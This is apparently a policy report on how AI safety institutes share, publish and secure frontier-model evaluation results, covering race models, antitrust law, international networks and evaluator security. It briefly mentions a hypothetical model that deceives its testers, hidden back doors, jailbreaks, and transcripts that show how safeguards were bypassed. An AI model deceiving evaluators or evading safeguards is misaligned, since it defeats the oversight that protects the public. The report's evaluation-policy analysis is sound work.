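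CAISI's work with OpenMined began in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the project will use OpenMined's software and should inform voluntary standards. The announcement describes plans, so it doesn't show that the method works on a leading model.

A larger pilot followed in August. Google DeepMind let two outside evaluators, the nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. AVERI used questions that no model had seen, from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. Google could not see the evaluators' questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's parameters, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

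This pilot used a real commercial model and real secret questions, but the protection was incomplete. Each side was supposed to inspect the other's code or confirm that any hidden parts used only approved functions. Trask and colleagues admit that they could not do this for all of Google's code, because rewriting it would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The evaluators also had to rely on Google's services to sign and verify the report on what the enclave was running, even though they were testing Google's model.

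None of these pilots pooled scores from several developers. An institute that tested five companies' models with the same method would still have five scores, and publishing their average would carry the same risks as before.

The method may also be hard to apply to the largest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published before the Gemini pilot, argued that it had to become much more efficient to be practical for frontier models. The August pilot ran on a machine with one graphics processor, but Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need many connected machines. For now, they see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles, since the encryption slows the computer by less than 5%.

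## Whether developers and the public should see the comparison

An institute that has compared several developers' models must decide who sees the comparison. UK AISI shared its early results mainly with government and AI companies, though its statement does not specify whether any company saw results for a rival's unreleased model.

### What each recipient could do with a result

The developer of the tested model has the clearest use for a result, because it can add safeguards, delay the release or look for the cause of an unexpected ability. Sharing a model's results with its own developer reveals nothing to competitors, but the developer may learn something about secret test questions or quote only the flattering results in its marketing.

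If a new training method has made one company's model deceive its testers, a rival about to try the same method could use the result as a warning. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists faster learning from failures among the benefits of sharing incidents between developers. But the rival could also learn from a full record how good an unreleased product is, and perhaps that its release is near. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's models in 2025, but only on models that were already public.

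Other government departments could use the results to prepare for a model before its release. A cyber security agency could press hospitals and power companies to fix old software, and ministers could ask the developer to wait. A department that carries out cyber attacks might use the same results to choose a model. Institutes in other countries may also want the results, which are usually shared with conditions on who else may read them.

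The public could use a comparison to choose a product, check the institute's work or ask why a minister ignored a warning. But rival developers and attackers can also read anything the institute publishes.

### Would developers slow down if they knew where their rivals stood?

The argument for showing developers the comparison has five premises:

1. A developer can't measure its rivals' unreleased models.
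2. It tends to overestimate them.
3. A developer that thinks a rival is close or ahead spends less time on safety.
4. The institute's comparison would correct the overestimate, and the developer would believe it.
5. A developer that learned it had more time would spend some of it on safety.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a costly overestimate in the nuclear arms race. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated how many long-range missiles it had, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. When it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Correcting the error did not end the build-up, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

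In a similar case in AI, DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about six months closer to the leading American models than CAISI's did. An American company that relied on DeepSeek's figures would have overestimated its rival, and CAISI's comparison could have corrected the error. One case does not show that developers usually make this mistake.

They can also underestimate each other, and then accurate information can make them hurry. The US government knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated how advanced it was, and President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American programme a low priority. He changed his mind after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed in January 1958.

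An institute could not avoid this problem by sharing only reassuring comparisons. If it normally told a leading developer when rivals were far behind, the developer would soon take silence as a sign that its rivals were close.

### A race in which the best score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each developer has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a developer down, so its score is *x − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

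In the model, a developer values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". When *e* is 1, a developer considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

If two developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety *s*, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, while losing would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the rival to overtake.

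If each developer knows only its own capability, its best choice in a two-developer race is *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose *e* is 1, *µ* is 2 and the leader's capability is 1.4. Without information about its rival, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7 and the risk of disaster is 30%. An institute then shows both developers the comparison:

| Rival's capability | Leader's lead | Risk before the comparison | Risk after it |
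|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 30% | 20% |

With these settings, the comparison reduces the risk only if the rival is less than half as capable as the leader. That is true in half of all races, but the average risk still rises from 33% to 42%. Once the leader is completely safe, a larger lead can't reduce the risk further, so the gains from large leads don't make up for the losses from small ones.

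Other settings give different averages. The figures below come from putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

| Race | Developers know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 developers, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 developers, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 developers, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

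According to the paper's summary, danger increases as developers know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is too strong, as the authors acknowledge in the body of the paper. When enmity is low and cutting corners gives a big advantage, the race can be safer if everyone knows everyone's capability than if each developer knows only its own. With five developers, roughly the number that lead the field today, seeing the comparison makes almost no difference to safety in this example.

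In the model, complete ignorance is always the safest state, but an institute could not create it because developers test their own AI systems. The institute can only choose whether to tell each developer about the others.

The model also leaves out systematic overestimation of rivals, the mistake at the centre of the argument for disclosure, because its developers know either their rivals' capabilities or the correct odds. Under the same formulas, if the leader in the example wrongly believed that its rival had a capability of 1.2 instead of 0.6, it would act as if its lead were 0.2 and accept an 80% risk. Accurate data would cut that risk to 20%.

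Whether a comparison helps depends on what it would reveal. It could calm a leading developer that wrongly believes a rival is close behind, but it would alarm one whose rival really is close. For example, within weeks of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that could finish UK AISI's simulated network attack, so a comparison would probably have confirmed their fears.

### A race with more luck

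In the 2013 model, the developer with the better score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with a probability. If *k* is a competitor's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating a single rival is

P(i wins) = exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ))

where *m*, which they call decisiveness, measures how much a small lead matters. Suppose two competitors are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% if *m* is 1, to 65% if *m* is 6 and to 88% if *m* is 20.

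They find that revealing capabilities raises the risk only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, it starts to raise the risk when *m* reaches 6. Below that, rivals gain so little from cutting corners that even close ones stay careful, and those who discover they are far apart compete less.

An institute would therefore want to know how decisive the AI race is, or at least how decisive developers think it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues think competitors see a race as more decisive when they expect fast, predictable progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates were much firmer, and the American and British governments had more reason to think extra effort would win the race.

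For AI, the evidence is mixed. The paper predicts high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one, as most new AI models do. But OpenAI kept competing after Anthropic reached a milestone a few weeks before it, which suggests that small leads aren't decisive. A developer that expects AI to speed up its own research might still believe that the next small lead will be decisive.

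Companies that are far behind may not behave as calmly as they do in these models. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, finds that if competitors are moderately hostile, the trailing one does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that between highly hostile competitors, a larger gap raises the risk. Telling a developer exactly how far behind it is could encourage it to take more risks.

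Both race models also assume that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, but every AI developer releases its own systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk of disaster depend on the loser's safety too, the race became more dangerous regardless of what the competitors knew about each other.

The historical cases are too few to settle the question, and they are meant to illustrate the model rather than test it. South Africa's case supports secrecy, since the country built six nuclear weapons without public tests between 1979 and 1990 and its programme did not set off a race with its rivals. None of the cases concerns companies that want customers and can be taken to court, so they are weak evidence about what OpenAI or Google would do with a rival's score.

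### The advice from 2023

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) considered what developers should tell each other about their test results. The group included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that pre-release results could reveal a coming product and lead competitors to rush out their own with less time for safety. Dangerous capabilities often go with general ability, so a company could also learn from a rival's results that it was falling behind, and cut corners to catch up.

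Under their suggested policy, developers would promptly report important alignment problems, meaning a model's tendencies to use its abilities harmfully. They would normally describe the model's training only in outline, but would give more detail if a particular method seemed to be the cause. For dangerous capabilities, they would report only that a model had passed a certain threshold, and would share more when the model was released.

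Shevlane and colleagues note that developers can set the thresholds high to avoid revealing detailed information. Rivals who see an alert at 75 out of 100 learn only that a model scored at least 75, while alerts at 50, 55, 60 and so on would let them work out almost the exact score. High thresholds also trigger fewer alerts, so developers have fewer occasions to panic.

But the alerts that do go out could have the largest effect, because every other company learns from each one that someone has a model with an alarming new ability. And if a developer's own model has passed the threshold and the developer has received no alert about anyone else's, it can conclude that it is alone in the lead.

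The authors offered this policy as an illustration and did not test it. It would suit an institute better than a group of developers in one respect. The institute could apply the same test to every model, so no company could avoid sending an alert by choosing an easier test.

### Publishing the results

UK AISI said it published the trends report to improve public understanding, because people needed accessible, data-driven information to navigate rapid change. Publication also makes governments more accountable, since voters can't hold ministers responsible for ignoring a warning that was kept confidential.

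Published results can also help defenders. UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks gave banks and hospitals a rough idea of how long they had before attackers could download models with similar abilities. Confidential briefings could reach the largest organisations, but not every company with vulnerable software.

Publication also exposes an institute's mistakes. CAISI published the benchmarks and weights behind its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, so readers could question its choices. Outsiders lose this check when an institute stops publishing, as CAISI reportedly has.

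The main security objection to disclosure is that results can guide attackers. Shevlane and colleagues warn that evidence of a new offensive ability could encourage spending on weapons, cyber attacks or digital oppression. They compare this to the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Test questions and elicitation methods may be even more useful to an attacker, who could train another model on the questions or copy the methods.

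An institute can reduce this danger by publishing a score without the questions or methods, but this makes the score harder for outsiders to check. The danger is also smaller after a model's public release, because attackers can already experiment with the model and so learn less from its score than they would have before.

Developers have commercial reasons to object. A low score could drive away customers even if an unfamiliar harness caused it, and a high score on a dangerous task could lead to calls for restrictions. A company could also benefit from a frightening result, because customers may take it as proof that the model is powerful.

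For an institute that relies on voluntary access, the most serious worry is that developers will become less candid. A company that expects to read its results in the press could refuse to supply a version of its model without safeguards, give less help with elicitation, or wait until release to submit the model. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence that it has happened. UK AISI named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its cyber reports during 2026. When British access to new models was interrupted that September, press reports attributed the interruption to a White House request, not to anything the institute had published.

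### Competition law

Showing developers each other's results could also create legal problems. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead warns that exchanging sensitive information can help competitors coordinate even without a formal agreement.

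Sending the information through a common hub does not remove this risk. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two recent US appeals court rulings on pricing software both depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public data. In February 2026, the British competition authority began investigating whether major hotel chains had shared information through a data provider they all used. In the European Union, enforcers can act against an information exchange without proving a formal agreement.

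These cases involve commercial services, not a government body that tests for dangerous capabilities. The closest analysis is Felstead's discussion of a "mutual auditor", an idea proposed by Alaga and Schuett. Each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor. If any developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the auditor would tell the others, and all of them would pause some of their work.

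Felstead thinks a court might see this as an agreement to limit output, because one company's test result would hold back another company's product. The auditor's independence and the objectivity of its tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. The risk is small if a company decides to pause independently, and a pause required by law would not break antitrust law. An institute that sends alerts would therefore be legally safer if it did not make developers promise to respond in a particular way.

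The antitrust risk also depends on what an institute shares. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts technical warnings about threats with discussions of capabilities, release dates and the pace of development, which are closer to the decisions on which companies compete. American enforcers said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. By this reasoning, telling developers about an attack that defeats several models' safeguards would be less risky than telling them that a rival's unreleased model had scored 80 on a hacking test.

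Supporters of disclosure hope that developers will see the comparison and slow down, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a coordinated slowdown could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output. If several companies received each other's scores and then delayed their models at the same time, a plaintiff could cite the shared scores as evidence of a secret understanding. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit has already accused leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

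Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. OpenAI said it did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of an exemption and compared it to "moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use it to keep competitors out.

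Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the enforcers. One said that a Supreme Court ruling arguably prevents courts from accepting safety benefits as an excuse for harm to competition. In December 2024, the enforcers withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Even new guidelines would not stop private lawsuits, though a company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

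### Four ways to share

An institute does not have to choose between publishing everything and telling no one. Its main options are:

| Option | What a rival learns | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full results | How far ahead or behind it is | Others can check the comparison | Can start a race or reveal a product before release |
| Pooled trend | Roughly how fast the field is moving | The public can follow progress | Can hide a single leader |
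| Threshold alert | That some model has passed a set level | Gives a quick warning with little detail | Can alarm competitors |
| Private feedback | Nothing | The developer can fix problems | No one else can prepare |

Pooled trends are a less safe compromise than they may seem, because they can reveal individual scores when there are few contributors. They would also do little to correct a developer's view of its rivals. In the earlier example of five developers with an average score of 52, the developer that scored 60 could work out that the other four averaged 50 and conclude that it was probably in the lead, when it was 20 points behind the top scorer.

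Each option suits a different recipient. Private feedback should go to every tested developer, since it helps with safety without giving competitors any information. Government departments that can act on a warning should get a threshold alert immediately, with the full results if they need them. The public can see trends at any time and named results once a model is on sale, because rivals can test it by then anyway. The institute should still leave out test questions and any methods that would help an attacker.

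The harder decision is whether rivals should hear about an unreleased model. An institute can easily justify warning them about a flaw that their own models may share, because the warning gives them something to fix without revealing who is ahead. Sharing a capability ranking is much harder to justify, because it would help only if developers overestimate rivals that are far behind and respond to better information by slowing down, and there is little evidence that they do either. An institute could start to test this with released models, by asking developers to estimate their rivals' scores before it publishes the results.

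## Sharing results between institutes in different countries

Sharing a result with an institute in another country is less likely to start a race than sharing it with a rival developer, because the institute does not sell models. The foreign institute may also have good reason to want the result, since only a few institutes test leading models before release, but people in many countries use those models or could be attacked by someone who does. Sharing is still risky, because the institute that shares a result can't control what happens to it abroad.

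### A proposal for what to share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes should share with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies founded in November 2024. For any information that would be useful to share, it proposes asking whether the information includes sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security.

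If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case. This sorts the information into three groups:

| Group | What it contains |
|---|---|
| "No brainers" (share by default) | Lessons from running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
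| "Gray area" (decide case by case) | Preliminary research, detailed evaluation methods, forecasts and risk estimates, results of tests after release, results of earlier tests once the model is out |
| "High trust" (keep from the network) | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model parameters and other trade secrets |

Sharing anything in the first group has little downside because it reveals nothing about a particular company's model. Software such as UK AISI's Inspect lets other institutes start testing sooner, and a shared research agenda keeps them from duplicating work. Common evaluation standards would also spare companies from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Thurnherr would let each country decide how much risk to accept, but thinks institutes can agree on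 how likely an event is and what effects it would have. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would make it easier to set up an international reporting system later.

It is unclear whether institutes should share detailed methods, because these can include the test tasks and the techniques for eliciting a dangerous ability. Sharing them would let more institutes run the test, but if they leaked, attackers could use the same techniques. A leak could also ruin the test, since a developer might train on the tasks. The institute that wrote them would have to replace them, which could take months for a simulated network. It can avoid this risk by running the test itself and sending only the score, but then its partner has to trust the score.

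Forecasts help governments prepare for the same risks, but a forecast that a model will soon be useful for a particular crime could encourage a criminal to try to steal the model. Preliminary safety research can contain ideas that make models more capable, partly because safer systems are often more reliable.

The risk of sharing test results depends on when they are shared and how detailed they are. Before release, a leak could give a competitor or a hostile state valuable information about the model. The developer might then stop cooperating with the institute, which usually can't force it to cooperate. Sharing is safer after release, though a developer could still object if an institute passed on detailed results without asking.

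These rules protect developers when a warning would be most useful to other countries. An institute could still warn its partners without sharing the full result, by sending a threshold alert that does not name the company. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that future work should divide them further.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of institutes that hold a result. Suppose each institute has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is about 4% if two institutes hold the result and 18% if ten do. This is one reason to share sensitive results with a single ally before a whole network.

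Even harmless information takes staff time to prepare. Thurnherr also warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes rely on the same methods and nobody checks them independently. For example, a fault in a shared harness could affect every institute's results. The balance would change if governments could compel companies to provide information, because institutes would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

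### From two institutes to ten

Britain and the United States had already agreed to share more with each other than Thurnherr proposes sharing with the network. According to AISI's summary of their April 2024 agreement, the two institutes would test models jointly, share research and access to models, and enable experts to move between them.

The two institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and another of OpenAI's o1 that December. A joint test avoids part of the sharing problem because the developer can agree to both institutes' involvement from the start. Neither institute then has to send the other a result that the developer expected it to keep to itself.

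The wider network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members that attended its first meeting, in San Francisco, promised to share research, technical tools and the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which lets each member decide what to withhold.

The network's joint tests have mostly been used to develop testing methods. Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of one model to start working out how institutes should test together. The network describes this pilot in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* as a "proof-of-concept". An exercise published in July 2025 tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security.

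The network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as its coordinator for 2026. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* attributes the new name to a longer-term emphasis on rigorous, comparable evaluation rather than "institutional safety frameworks".

Members meeting in San Diego in 2025 agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test. But AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists what information to share as an open question. A detailed account of a test makes its result easier to check, but it can also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

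When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, Canada's institute argued for being as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive datasets and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start by asking who will use a result and what finding would change that person's next step. The same question could help an institute decide what to send abroad, since a partner that would respond the same way to a score of 70 or 80 does not need the exact figure.

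The network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at the time of the Seoul meeting. The document covers how to choose tests, elicit a model's abilities, keep logs and make results comparable. If institutes followed it, they could use one another's results with fewer adjustments. But it applies only to existing automated question-and-answer tests. It leaves out tests of agents, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. It therefore doesn't cover simulated cyber attacks, which have produced some of the most worrying results. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

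The network's public work consists mainly of shared methods and exercises. It has not announced a common store of evaluation results.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes kept working together after both changed their names. On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, they published a joint assessment of its cyber capabilities. Moonshot planned to make the model downloadable by 27 July, so the assessment gave defenders a few days' notice before attackers could run the model on their own machines.

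Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network attack. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model of the previous month, averaged 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes tested the American models with their external safeguards switched off.

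The results were preliminary. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for the other models.

Sharing was easy in this case because the model was already public and its developer was in neither country. The institutes did not have to reveal an unreleased product or risk losing access to a domestic company's models. The written findings name the Chinese models but describe the leading American ones only as a group. The assessment shows that the two institutes can combine their work quickly, but it does not show whether they exchange results for unreleased American models.

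### The dispute over British access

On 16 June 2026, a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four days earlier, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because separating foreign nationals from the rest would have been difficult, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The restrictions were temporary.

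Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said publicly that only a set of American organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to include international partners. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access. He added that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

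The White House's role is less certain. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Confirmation from both governments makes the report more credible, but neither official was named and neither government had published the request. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The British government said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

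The White House's request may not explain why UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but the model had come out more than three weeks before the request became public, and the reports do not give the date of the request. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

The reports also differ on whether the policy was new. The US official said it had applied to "every new frontier model", but *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, called it a change. UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra doesn't show which account is right, because American agencies could have tested that model first.

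On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on the record that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He said Britain had worked with the US government to keep its pre-release access, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III with helping the talks, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Telegraph was the first to claim that Washington had reversed its policy, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

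The length of the interruption depends on when it began. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time from Bloomberg's report on 25 September to Narayan's announcement. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 41 days, and even that assumes UK AISI received the model in October, which Narayan did not say. As of 25 November, AISI's list of posts included no evaluation of Mythos 5.1, though the institute may have tested the model without publishing the results. It later published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but those results don't show what access it had to Anthropic's models.

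Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but The Indian Express reported him as saying that a country which relies on others' technology must be realistic about how permanent any outcome will be. Thurnherr had grouped Britain with the United States as countries that had better information than the rest of the network because they had leading AI companies. The dispute suggested that Britain's position was weaker, because its access to American companies' models also depended on the US government.

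### How one missing developer distorts an average

If an institute loses access to one developer's models, the average of its remaining results can change even if no model gets better or worse. Suppose five developers improve by five points between each round of testing. The institute tests all of them in the first and third rounds but has no access to Developer A in the second:

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
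|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80 | 85 (not tested) | 90 |
| Developer B | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Developer C | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Developer D | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Developer E | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| True average | 52 | 57 | 62 |
| Average of tested models | 52 | 50 | 62 |

The institute's average falls by 2 points and then rises by 12, although every developer improves steadily. A minister who saw only the average might be reassured after the second round and alarmed after the third.

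If one of *n* developers is missing, the error in the average is

(true average − missing score) / (*n* − 1)

In the second round, the error is (57 − 85) / 4, or −7 points. If Developer E had been missing instead, the error would have been +5.5 points, and the average would have risen from 52 to 62.5, a rise of about twice the true gain.

The institute can avoid the false fall by comparing only the developers it tested in both rounds. The average of the other four rose from 45 to 50, which matches the true gain of 5 points only because Developer A also improved by 5 points. If A had jumped from 80 to 95, the true average would have risen by 7 points, and the institute would have missed the extra progress.

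Reporting a range is safer. Assuming A's model did not get worse, it would have scored between 80 and the maximum of 100 in the second round, which puts the average of all five between 56 and 60. This range accounts for the uncertainty about the missing model and still shows that the field improved.

An institute should not assume that the missing developer is typical. A government worried about security is most likely to restrict the models it considers most powerful, so the missing score may well be the highest. The average will then tend to be too low when an accurate warning matters most. The institute can normally fill part of the gap by testing the public version after release, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to approved American organisations even after launch.

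A partner institute could fill the gap if it had run the same test under the same conditions. In the example, sending only the true average of 57 would not protect Developer A, because the receiving institute could work out the total and subtract the four scores it already has to get A's score of 85. The partner would reveal less by saying that A scored between 80 and 90. The receiving institute could then put the average between 56 and 58, which is precise enough to follow the trend.

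## Keeping the results secure

Results that an institute never sends abroad can still leak through theft, an employee's carelessness or the actions of a model under test. The harm depends on what leaks, because an institute may hold test questions, transcripts of test runs and logins for the models themselves as well as scores.

### What a thief could use

Scores are mainly useful to competitors and foreign governments. A rival could learn how good an unreleased model is, and a spy agency could use the scores to choose which company to steal from. But scores can't themselves be used to attack a target such as a hospital, and they lose much of their value once the model is released.

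Test questions stay sensitive for as long as the institute uses them, because a developer that obtained them could train its models on them. Questions about biology or chemistry might also show a criminal which steps experts consider hardest. Replacing stolen tests can take months.

Losing a transcript can be worse than losing the test questions alone, because it also contains the model's answers. If the safeguards were off, the answers may include a working cyber attack or advice that the public version would refuse to give. A thief could also train another model to imitate the answers, a technique known as distillation. Transcripts of safeguard tests may show exactly how the testers got around a model's protections.

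Developers gave the British and American institutes deep access to their systems in 2025, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. A thief with a stolen login could ask a developer's model new questions, perhaps with its safeguards off. An institute still takes on less risk if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can cancel a stolen login once somebody notices the theft, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the model's parameters.

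### The RUSI taskforce's seven risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran a taskforce on how outside evaluators can use advanced models securely. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, present its findings from three workshops and consultations with experts, 39 people in all. They list seven risks:

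- **Model theft:** someone copies the model's parameters or trains an imitation on its answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden back door.
- **Jailbreak:** someone gets around the safeguards without altering the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive information by mistake.
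- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** a login keeps working after the evaluation has ended, and someone misuses it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause harm, as a possible result of these seven.

Two incidents outside model testing involved situations similar to an institute's. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen the digital keys of a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to take large amounts of data. Like the chatbot's provider, an institute would be a trusted third party with access to several companies' secrets.

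Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. Medium means that the access clearly helps but is not the main route, and low means that it helps only indirectly. Their full matrix has eight kinds of access, and the four below are closest to what an institute might have:

| Risk | Running the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals | Evaluation data and results |
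|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High | Low |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High | Not rated |
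| Weaponisation (outcome) | Medium | Medium | High | Low |

The last column matters most for a registry. Its only high rating is for accidental exposure, so an institute should guard against open folders and misdirected emails as well as skilled hackers. Jailbreaks are rated medium because results can reveal a model's known weaknesses and defences.

Hurel and colleagues consider evaluation data and results one of the least risky kinds of access overall. This may understate the risk for a government institute, because their analysis covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. A store with results from five competing developers would attract more interest than one evaluator's files on a single model. But an institute can get help from its government's security agencies.

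The ratings are expert judgments, which the taskforce calls indicative, and nobody has yet checked them against a record of real breaches. Google, whose models are tested by outside evaluators, supported the project. The report states that its views are not necessarily Google's, and it argues for making access safer rather than refusing it. But most of the risks it covers concern the developer's property, and it gives less attention to keeping an evaluator's test questions secret from the developer.

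### How much access to give

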